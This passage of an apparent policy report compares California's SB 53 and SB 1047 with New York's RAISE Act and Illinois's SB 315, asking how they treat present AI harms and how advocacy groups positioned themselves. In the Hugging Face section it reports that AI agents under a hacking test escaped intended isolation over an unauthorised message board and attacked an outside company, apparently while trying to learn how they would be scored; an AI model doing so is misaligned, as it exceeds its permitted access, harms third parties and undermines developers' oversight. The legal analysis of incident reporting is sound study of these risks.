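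*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, includes Hochul's memo on the agreement and the new fines. The table compares these with the June version of the act and with SB 53.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June | RAISE Act as agreed in December | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours after the developer becomes aware of it | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
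| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

The new wording on incidents may matter because the 72 hours start only when a company "determines" that an incident has happened, so a company that suspects one can investigate first. New York would still usually get reports sooner than California. The agreement also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports and oversee developers, and gave it the power to make rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has a more limited role.

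Sources disagree on whether the final RAISE Act requires audits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed a yearly independent audit among the act's requirements, and Dance/NYC had also mentioned third-party audits. But *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, reported in 2026 that audit requirements had survived in neither the Californian nor the New York law. MultiState is more likely to be right about the final law, since Davis Wright Tremaine was writing before the legislature had passed the amending bill.

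Because SB 53 was the model for New York, the September cuts in Sacramento had effects beyond California. For instance, the $1 million fine came from a late compromise in Sacramento and then helped to bring down a $10 million fine in New York. Encode had defended the Californian compromise and supported the stronger New York bill. It couldn't have known in September that Hochul would use the compromise to weaken that bill, but as a co-sponsor of the first law of its kind, it could have expected other states to copy the law.

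The states also faced federal pressure to adopt similar rules. On 11 December, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, partly because companies might face fifty different sets of rules. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California for reducing that "patchwork". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also described the final changes as bringing the act into line with SB 53.

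Bores still judged that the law had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Encode's view of the December agreement is not known. Billen's praise in June was for the stronger version, so it doesn't show approval of the agreement.

### Audits return in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, Wiener said it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In the same article, he predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, but they returned sooner, in Illinois.

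In 2026, Encode and the other youth groups had no documented role in Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 813 or AB 1405, or OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53. They may have lobbied for any of these without attracting attention.

Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 is largely a copy of the California and New York laws, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. Its main addition is that large developers must hire independent auditors to check their compliance. Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that the Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 in May 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws, counted it as enacted by October. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

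Critics in Illinois asked who would be qualified to do the audits. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that the first version of the bill would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Amendments then set out who could do the audits and what they should include. TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. A coalition of start-ups said the audits would be expensive for small companies, although the revenue threshold exempts almost all of them for now.

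OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, as did Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI. Schweikert reported that Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency had all helped to shape the amendments. According to MultiState, OpenAI saw matching state laws as a way to create a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but was now supporting a frontier bill with audits, although this bill was narrower and created no civil liability. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI governance at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or make modest ones permanent.

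**California.** Newsom signed another law on outside checks, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. It creates a system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, and sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* described this as one of the working group's main recommendations. But the system is voluntary for developers. The law may help produce the qualified auditors that Illinois will need in 2028. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state, but it is unclear whether it became law.

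On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The month before, models OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and the law had not required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

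The gap in the law came partly from its wording. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the September 2025 amendments had narrowed some other kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI's proposal was also narrow, defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it would not cover a model that escaped its controls and stayed inside OpenAI's own systems.

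## What do the bills and the groups' other campaigns do about present harms?

In August 2024, Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, but he pointed to Encode's other campaigns. How much the frontier bills themselves do about present harms depends mainly on how they define the harms and companies they cover and the incidents those companies must report.

### The legal definitions

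Governor Hochul signed the promised amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares the amended act with SB 53 and with the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom. The sources for the first two are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The sources for SB 1047 are three legal summaries: Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* and an article on the law blog Inside Global Tech.

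| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths and injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
| How the model causes the harm | Helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it; other grave harms to public safety of similar severity | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of its developer or user | Same as SB 53 |
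| Developers covered | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or adapt one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Incidents to report | Events that increase the risk of a critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone dies or is injured; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
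| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

New York copied California's definitions almost word for word. This made the RAISE Act broader in one respect, because the June 2025 version had required 100 deaths or serious injuries. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, that version also made developers report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The amended act mostly requires reports after harm has happened.

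The amended text also settles two questions that the December agreement left open. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time just by putting off a formal decision. The act does not require independent audits.

Both laws cover a harm only if it is large enough and the model caused it in one of the listed ways. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers.

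### A hiring tool that rejects Black applicants

Many of the tools employers use to sort job applications are small, specialised systems whose makers aren't frontier developers. If one of these tools rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, none of the three bills applies.

The employer might instead use a large general-purpose model, whose developer would be covered. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lists discrimination among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe. Rejecting an applicant is not a cyberattack, a theft or a model escaping human control, so the harm would not count as a catastrophe even if the tool had cost Black workers billions of dollars in wages. SB 1047 had a wider category of "other grave harms", but it was limited to public safety and security, which discrimination in hiring would hardly fit.

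The developer therefore has nothing to report. It could promise in its frontier AI framework to test for discrimination, as Nvidia's safety policy does to some extent. However, SB 53 defines the framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the developer could argue that the state can't fine it for breaking a promise about anything else.

Employers still have to obey ordinary anti-discrimination law, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other legal duties in place. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have made employers disclose when they used automated systems for decisions such as reprimands and promotions (Mithani, 2025, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*). Newsom vetoed it in 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53. He called it too broad and said that forthcoming privacy regulations might deal with the issue.

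### A chatbot linked to one teenager's suicide

In this hypothetical case, a teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it. The chatbot runs on a frontier model from a large developer, because no frontier bill would apply if it ran on a small model.

One death is far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50. Several such deaths in different homes would probably not count together, because the definition requires a single incident. The conduct also fits the definition poorly, because encouraging suicide is a separate crime from murder in California and isn't on SB 53's list.

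A single death could be enough to require a report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both require one when "loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury, and neither sets a minimum number of victims or defines loss of control. If someone died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it against its developer's instructions, the family's lawyer could argue that the developer had lost control of the chatbot. The developer would answer that it could have corrected the chatbot or switched it off at any time. The developer's reading seems closer to what the legislators meant, but the wording helps explain why Wiener told the Assembly committee that such cases "may or may not" fall under the bill.

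Even if the family's reading prevailed, the developer would only have to tell a state office. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so the parents might never see the report. They could file one themselves, but the state is only required to review reports from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public.

Other laws do more to address present harms. AB 316, which Newsom signed in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense in a civil case that the AI acted autonomously. The rule applies to models of any size, regardless of how many people were harmed.

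### A sexual deepfake of a student

None of the three bills would require a report if a student used an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual image and shared it around the school. Such apps can run on models much smaller than a frontier model. Even if the image came from a frontier model, nobody would have died or suffered a bodily injury, and the harm to the victim's dignity and reputation isn't the sort of property damage the bills describe. Even ten thousand victims would make no difference, because making a sexual image isn't among the conduct the bills list.

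SB 53 makes frontier developers publish any general restrictions on how people may use a new model, so a developer that bans sexual deepfakes would have to include the ban in its transparency report. But the state can't use SB 53 to fine a developer for failing to enforce the ban. The law makes companies comply with their frameworks on catastrophic risk, and its rule against misleading statements also covers catastrophic risk.

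### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The remaining case actually happened, and it is closer to what the legislators who wrote the bills had in mind. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability.

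METR published its findings on the agents' behaviour on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them, and less to steal the answers.

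SB 53 was in force by then. The attack appears to fit the law's description of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and perhaps also its description of a model evading its developer's control. But there is no sign that the attack killed or injured anyone or did a billion dollars of damage. That rules out three of the four kinds of reportable incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, model theft that causes injury, and loss of control that causes injury.

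Deception of the developer is harder to rule out, because it doesn't require an injury. The agents may have been getting round OpenAI's controls when they used an unauthorised board. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one was designed to test hacking. California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it didn't have to report the attack, but the law's wording leaves room for dispute.

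SB 1047 would most likely have required OpenAI to report the incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" or a critical failure of technical controls. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report what it found on 20 July. The original RAISE Act had a similar test, which New York dropped when it adopted California's definitions. The amended act takes effect too late to cover this incident, and its definitions would have raised the same doubts as SB 53's.

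Two other SB 53 rules may matter here. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of that risk. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to keep agents isolated during tests and then failed to, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for that violation.

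On 30 September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations. So California could investigate the attack whether or not SB 53 required a report. But Hugging Face had noticed the attack and made it public, and the state can't count on the next victim to do the same.

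The Hugging Face attack and the teenager's death expose the same weakness in SB 53. The law ties most reports to harm that is very large or physical, so companies don't have to report many smaller harms or near misses that might warn of a disaster. A lower reporting threshold could cover both a chatbot death and an escaped agent, but it wouldn't cover the hiring tool, because its conduct isn't on the list.

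### Whistleblowers and public disclosure

The duty to report does little for AI justice, but SB 53's whistleblower rules, which give covered employees strong protection, might do more. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These rules cover dangers from a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size.

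Suppose a member of the safety team discovers that the company's model discriminates against Black job applicants. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the act. But the act also prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. If the employee reasonably believes the discrimination is illegal, a confidentiality agreement can't forbid reporting it. This protection is useful but narrow, because it applies only to employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, and the people who test a model for bias may belong to another team. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

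The companies' public documents are less useful to someone facing discrimination. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk but don't have to mention bias. Incident reports stay confidential. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027, and New York will follow a year later. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general publish an employee's complaint if doing so served the public interest.

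New York requires large developers to file an ownership statement with the new state office every two years, a rule that may interest critics of corporate power. For a private company, the statement includes everyone with a stake of at least 5%. The office can also recommend changes to the act, which gives campaigners a way to ask for broader reporting. The office would have to agree to recommend the change, and the legislature would have to pass it.

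### What became of CalCompute

CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, is the part of the frontier bills most clearly connected to AI justice. SB 53 calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and for wider access to computing power. A university team could use such a cluster to test large models for racial bias without depending on the companies that make them.

SB 53 also improved on the earlier plan for running CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have had the state commission consultants from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector. SB 53 instead created a consortium of 14 unpaid members. Six must come from outside universities and the technology industry, with three representing organisations of affected workers and three drawn from groups such as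 ethicists and consumer-rights advocates.

However, this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "establishes" the consortium, but didn't mention this condition. As of early October 2026, no appropriation for CalCompute is publicly known, and there is no sign that a cluster is operating.

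Even with funding, the consortium would only write a plan for a cluster. The plan is due by 1 January 2027 and must estimate the cost and suggest sources of money. The consortium then dissolves, and the legislature would still have to decide whether to build anything. CalCompute has so far given researchers and community groups no computing power.

### Campaigns against deepfakes

The groups' other campaigns have done more about present harms than the bills have. Encode celebrated a "key victory" after months of advocacy for a bipartisan federal bill against intimate image abuse. The bill was most likely the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid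 request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against platforms that don't.

Under this law, the student in the earlier example, or someone acting for her, can ask a platform to take the image down, whichever model produced it. The act mainly concerns the people and platforms that spread images, and does little about the companies that offer tools for making them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had praised Encode's chapters in 2024, opposed the act because it expected platforms to meet the short deadline by deleting lawful material too.

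California went further against the makers of such tools in AB 621, which Newsom signed in 2025. According to Mithani, victims can sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps distribute a sexual deepfake, and companies that advertise "nudification" apps can be liable. In the same session Newsom vetoed SB 11, which would have extended the law on false impersonation to deepfakes more generally. He objected to the bill's requirement that tools for making deepfakes carry warning labels.

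### Replika and the chatbot bills

In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, complained to the FTC about Replika, an AI companion app. They accused its maker, Luka, of marketing it deceptively and designing it to make users emotionally dependent. The complaint relied on consumer-protection law, which can apply to small models and to harms short of a mass disaster.

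But the FTC can ignore a complaint. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots. Luka wasn't among them, and the FTC isn't publicly known to have taken any action against it. The complaint's influence on the order is hard to judge because lawsuits by bereaved parents had also drawn attention to the subject.

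State legislatures have acted more quickly. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots. Companies must tell users that the companion isn't a real person, have a procedure for referring users to help for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. Two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it, and backed AB 1064 instead. Newsom vetoed that bill, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that lacked strict safeguards and let children and their guardians sue.

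The Young People's Alliance took up a similar dispute in Hawaii. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Hawaii, Colorado, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled a new Oregon law on chatbots but protected companies more. All the bills except the one in Georgia exempted chatbots built into another service, which might let companies such as Meta and Google avoid the rules. The most restrictive bills also allowed only the attorney general to enforce them. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

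Sam Hiner, who runs the Alliance, was campaigning for an alternative to Hawaii's SB 3001. He feared that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. The Chamber of Progress also objected to the bill, warning that companies might have to check users' ages or collect more data about them. By 18 March the bill had passed Hawaii's Senate and reached a hearing in the House. Arizona's and Georgia's bills had each passed one chamber, while Nebraska's seemed likely to die in committee.

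Hiner's objection could also apply to SB 53, which his group supported. Legislators might feel they have dealt with catastrophic risk when they have mainly required companies to describe their own precautions. SB 53, too, lets only the attorney general seek fines. The Alliance can reasonably answer that SB 53 was the first law of its kind and that the stronger SB 1047 had already failed, whereas in Hawaii a better bill still seemed possible. But a group has to judge each time whether a weak law is a first step or gives legislators an excuse to stop.

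Design It For Us has been less visible on chatbots and deepfakes. Its best-known cause is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which would have required companies to consider children's interests when designing online services that children are likely to use. That approach could apply to chatbots as well as social networks, but a federal judge blocked the law in March 2025 after a challenge from the technology industry.

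### Where the two concerns meet

On this evidence, the groups connect present harms with catastrophic risk much more through their range of campaigns than through the frontier bills. The federal licence that Encode proposed in 2023 would have put bias tests and weapons tests in the same law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no rule against discrimination, sexual deepfakes or ordinary chatbot harms. They address those subjects only through the narrow rule on employment contracts, the disputed meaning of "loss of control" and an unfunded plan for a computing cluster.

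The groups can address different harms through separate bills without being inconsistent. California's constitution limits each bill to a single subject, and specialised laws are often easier to pass and enforce than broad ones.

The groups' best-documented work on present harms in 2025 and 2026 concerns sexual images, companion chatbots and children online. Some of these harms fall unequally, since most victims of sexual deepfakes are women and girls. But none of this work deals with biased decisions about jobs or bail, and Encode has no documented role in the campaign for SB 7. Encode's present campaigns therefore pair catastrophic risk more with child safety than with racial bias, the issue that first concerned its founder.

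Encode's work in 2025 against a federal ban on state AI laws addressed both present harms and catastrophic risk. The proposed ban would have threatened state rules on hiring algorithms and chatbots as well as the frontier bills. Trump's December executive order against state AI laws raised a similar problem. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order directed the FTC to examine whether state laws against bias force AI models to give false results. A group that wants states to regulate either discrimination or catastrophic risk has a reason to oppose such measures.

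## How did ethics-oriented and civil-rights groups respond?

Ethics-oriented and civil-rights groups have been more willing to join Encode in criticising AI companies than to campaign for its frontier bills. None are listed as opponents of SB 1047 or SB 53 in the main committee lists, but several of the best-known groups aren't on those lists at all.

Those absences are easy to misread because some of the same groups have said a great deal about AI catastrophe in general. Someone can dislike talk of extinction and still think well of Encode. For example, Margaret Mitchell helped write DAIR's reply to the pause letter in 2023 and signed Encode Justice's AI 2030 platform a year later. So it matters whether a remark was about Encode, a bill or neither.

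### Joint letters on OpenAI and the federal ban

In August 2025, safety-oriented researchers and Californian community organisations published an open letter about OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI had begun in 2015 as a non-profit, which still controlled the company that sold its products. OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control, but critics suspected it would lose its real power. More than 100 people and organisations signed the letter, according to Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions* (2025). They asked OpenAI seven questions, including whether its charitable mission would still come first, what would happen to the caps on investors' profits, and what it planned for artificial general intelligence.

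The organisers were EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and non-profit organisations associated with the San Francisco Foundation; the Midas Project, a watchdog group; and the lead writers of an earlier campaign, Not For Private Gain, who included Encode's Nathan Calvin. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the San Francisco Foundation signed.

The organisers didn't have to agree on why OpenAI was dangerous. Calvin accused the company of "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future". Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, who co-chaired EyesOnOpenAI, talked about the "billions in charitable assets" entrusted to OpenAI and said the public deserved a say. Someone worried about catastrophe may want a non-profit in charge because it could put safety before profit, while a community organisation may care more about what happens to the money, but both would want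 answers to the same questions.

Encode's legal argument also suited a mixed coalition because it relied on OpenAI's stated mission to benefit all of humanity, so signers didn't have to accept any forecast about AI. Encode reasoned that this mission made everyone a legal beneficiary with a stake in the outcome. This uses the term loosely, since in American law the state attorney general usually enforces a charity's purpose. EyesOnOpenAI had already been writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

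The campaign against the federal ban on state AI laws worked in a similar way. On 28 June 2025 Encode, the Young People's Alliance and two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and Fairplay, led more than 140 organisations in a letter to the Senate. They warned that the ban would stop states from regulating sexualised AI companions and social-media algorithms, and from protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection was then one of the two main parts of SB 53, so Encode was also defending its own bill, but most of the letter was about children. When 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the ban, Billen welcomed their letter and mentioned deepfake pornography and fraud against the elderly.

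Encode emphasised present harms far more in this campaign than in its testimony for either California bill. Catastrophic risk would have been an odd theme, since Encode's allies worked on present harms and the ban threatened laws on nearly every AI subject. The alliance also seems to have helped SB 53. Eleven days after the letter to the Senate, Bruce Reed, the head of AI at Common Sense Media, publicly called the bill "a smart, targeted step forward on AI safety, security, and transparency". The timing suggests that the fight over the ban brought Common Sense Media closer to SB 53, though the group may already have been considering the bill.

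At least one youth group besides Encode has such allies. SB 1050, a California bill sponsored by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, requires advertisers to disclose when a person in an advertisement is synthetic. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Bauer-Kahan named a national youth group on AI among the bill's supporters, along with the California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media.

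### What ethics-oriented people said about Encode

Alondra Nelson, a leading figure in AI ethics and an important ally of Encode Justice, praised the group for bringing policy issues "to life." She was talking about the students' part in the 2022 Blueprint, before the group took up catastrophic risk, so her praise doesn't show what she thought of that change.

The July 2023 roundtable with Vice President Harris, which covered advanced AI among other subjects, came two months after Revanur announced the change. The White House evidently thought Encode Justice belonged among civil-rights leaders, but because Harris's office chose the guests, the invitation doesn't show how those leaders regarded Revanur or her new interest.

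The signatures on AI 2030 are better evidence, because Mitchell and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights signed it in 2024, when the group behind it was openly campaigning on catastrophic risk and SB 1047 was before the legislature. However, AI 2030 made far more demands about present harms than about catastrophe, and signing it did not mean taking a position on the bill.

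The Electronic Frontier Foundation's record is more mixed. In June 2024, it praised Encode Justice's chapters and offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended the bill. The next year, it opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode had most likely campaigned for. The foundation appears to have judged each of Encode's causes separately.

Most of the sharpest criticism of talk about AI catastrophe came before Encode's work on the subject. DAIR replied to the pause letter in March 2023, before Encode changed direction. Human Rights Watch and its co-signatories wrote to Congress that October, eight days before Encode published its licensing letter. AI Now published a civil-society statement during Britain's AI summit, three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

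Emily Bender's comments of May 2026 came after both California bills, but they were about AI companies' warnings. In August 2024, two House Democrats cited her testimony in a letter against SB 1047. The letter shows how opponents could use such criticism, but not that Bender opposed the bill.

### Positions on SB 1047 and SB 53

All the registered opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 were companies or business groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine opponents of SB 1047 in April 2024. By June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 21, including two that would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had made certain changes. One of them, the Civil Justice Association of California, sounds like a civil-rights group but lobbies to limit lawsuits against businesses. For SB 53, the same Assembly committee listed nine in September 2025, four of which wanted amendments.

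The table shows how other kinds of organisation appear on the same three lists. "Not listed" means only that the name is missing, not that the group opposed the bill or never commented on it elsewhere.

| Organisation | Field | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, California NAACP, Human Rights Watch | Civil and human rights | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
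| Latino Community Foundation | Funding for Latino-led groups | Not listed | Support | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Digital rights | Not listed | Support if amended | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Digital rights | Not listed | Support if amended | Support |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy, Center for Digital Democracy, Public Interest Privacy Center | Digital rights | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
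| SEIU California | Labour | Not listed | Support | Support |
| District Council of Iron Workers | Labour | Support | Not listed | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Labour | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Economic Security California Action | Economic justice | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| TechEquity Action | Economic justice | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| ForHumanity | Auditing of AI systems | Support | Not listed | Not listed |
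| AI Now Institute, DAIR, Algorithmic Justice League | AI ethics | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Common Sense Media | Child safety | Not listed | Not listed | Support |

SB 53 attracted more unions, more privacy groups and the largest child-safety organisation in the table, but not the main civil-rights organisations or AI ethics institutes. The California NAACP and Human Rights Watch opposed the bail algorithm in 2020, as Revanur did, but neither is on any of the three lists for the frontier bills.

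Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy was an earlier ally who had written an op-ed with Revanur about the Blueprint in 2022, and his organisation backed SB 53.

The lists are an imperfect record. The Iron Workers are on the first and third lists but not the second, which looks more like a lapse in paperwork than a union changing its position twice. In April 2024 the Senate committee's staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported SB 1047, but the Iron Workers are the only union on the staff's list.

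The June 2024 positions weren't final either. According to BillSponsor, Wiener amended SB 1047 four more times after that hearing, and legislative staff wrote at least three more analyses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy could have ended up fully supporting the bill, opposing it or doing neither. The June analysis lists their position but not the changes they wanted.

Some of the support for SB 53 may have been for an earlier, stronger version of the bill. Wiener removed the audits and cut the fines less than a week before the September hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

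### Other bills on discrimination

Organisations that work on discrimination also had more relevant bills to spend their time on. While SB 1047 was in the Senate, the legislature was also considering AB 2930, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decision tools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, AB 2930 would have required developers and users of these tools to assess the tools' impact every year and give the assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within seven days of a request. Users would also have had to notify people before a tool played a controlling part in an important decision about them. AB 2930 was meant for systems such as tools that screen job applicants, which no frontier bill covers. Bauer-Kahan's earlier bill, AB 331, would have prohibited "algorithmic discrimination" outright, but it had stalled in committee.

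Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee that strengthened SB 1047 that June, so she was working on both discrimination and catastrophic risk. Some groups may have left the frontier bills alone because they were busy with AB 2930, but the lists for SB 1047 don't record which groups were.

Nobody seems to have pressed the justice objection to SB 53 before the committee, though its staff had supplied most of the material. They wrote that deepfakes, bias and job displacement had already had real-world effects, while large-scale malicious use and loss of control were still matters of scientific debate. A critic could have asked why the state was legislating on the debated risks first. The trade associations instead argued that the bill would miss small but dangerous developers, expose trade secrets and punish paperwork errors with million-dollar fines. A year earlier, the California Chamber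 of Commerce had made an argument slightly closer to the justice objection when it complained that SB 1047 regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications".

### Why the supporters joined

It is hard to tell from the official record why unions and privacy groups backed SB 53. The committee's staff printed only one letter, from Anthropic, in the "arguments in support" section of their analysis. According to the CalMatters transcript, the only people who spoke for the bill at the hearing, besides Wiener and his two witnesses, represented the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the Omidyar Network. No union, privacy group or civil-rights organisation spoke on either side, perhaps because the committee had to meet at short notice.

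Parts of SB 53 may explain why some of these groups supported it. The planners of CalCompute must recommend ways to give priority to the state's current public workforce when staffing it. SEIU California represents many public employees, so it had a reason to support the bill unrelated to biological weapons. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, also supported the bill and had an obvious interest in its whistleblower protections. When the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded Oakland Privacy's support in early 2025, the bill contained little except those protections and CalCompute.

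Economic Security California Action gave the fullest explanation of its position in its 2024 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing power and the large models that smaller companies needed, and that they could offer better terms to firms they favoured because they also owned businesses that competed with those companies. SB 1047 therefore required cloud providers and frontier developers to publish uniform prices and prohibited anticompetitive pricing. DAIR had named the concentration of power among AI's present harms, and this rule, which SB 53 lacks, directly addressed that complaint.

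That left CalCompute as the main measure against concentrated power. Teri Olle told the Assembly committee in 2025 that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips used to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Microsoft rents out much of its computing power to other organisations. But the gap is 6,000-fold, so it would still be large after adjusting for that, and it helps explain why university researchers might want a public cluster.

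Bauer-Kahan valued CalCompute for reasons of justice. She told the committee that AI posed many risks to equity, that competition was one of the best ways to combat them, and that the cost of computing kept competitors out. Her point about cost is convincing, but her claim about competition is weaker. More competition could lower prices and reduce the power of a few companies, yet a hiring tool from a new company can discriminate as badly as one from Google.

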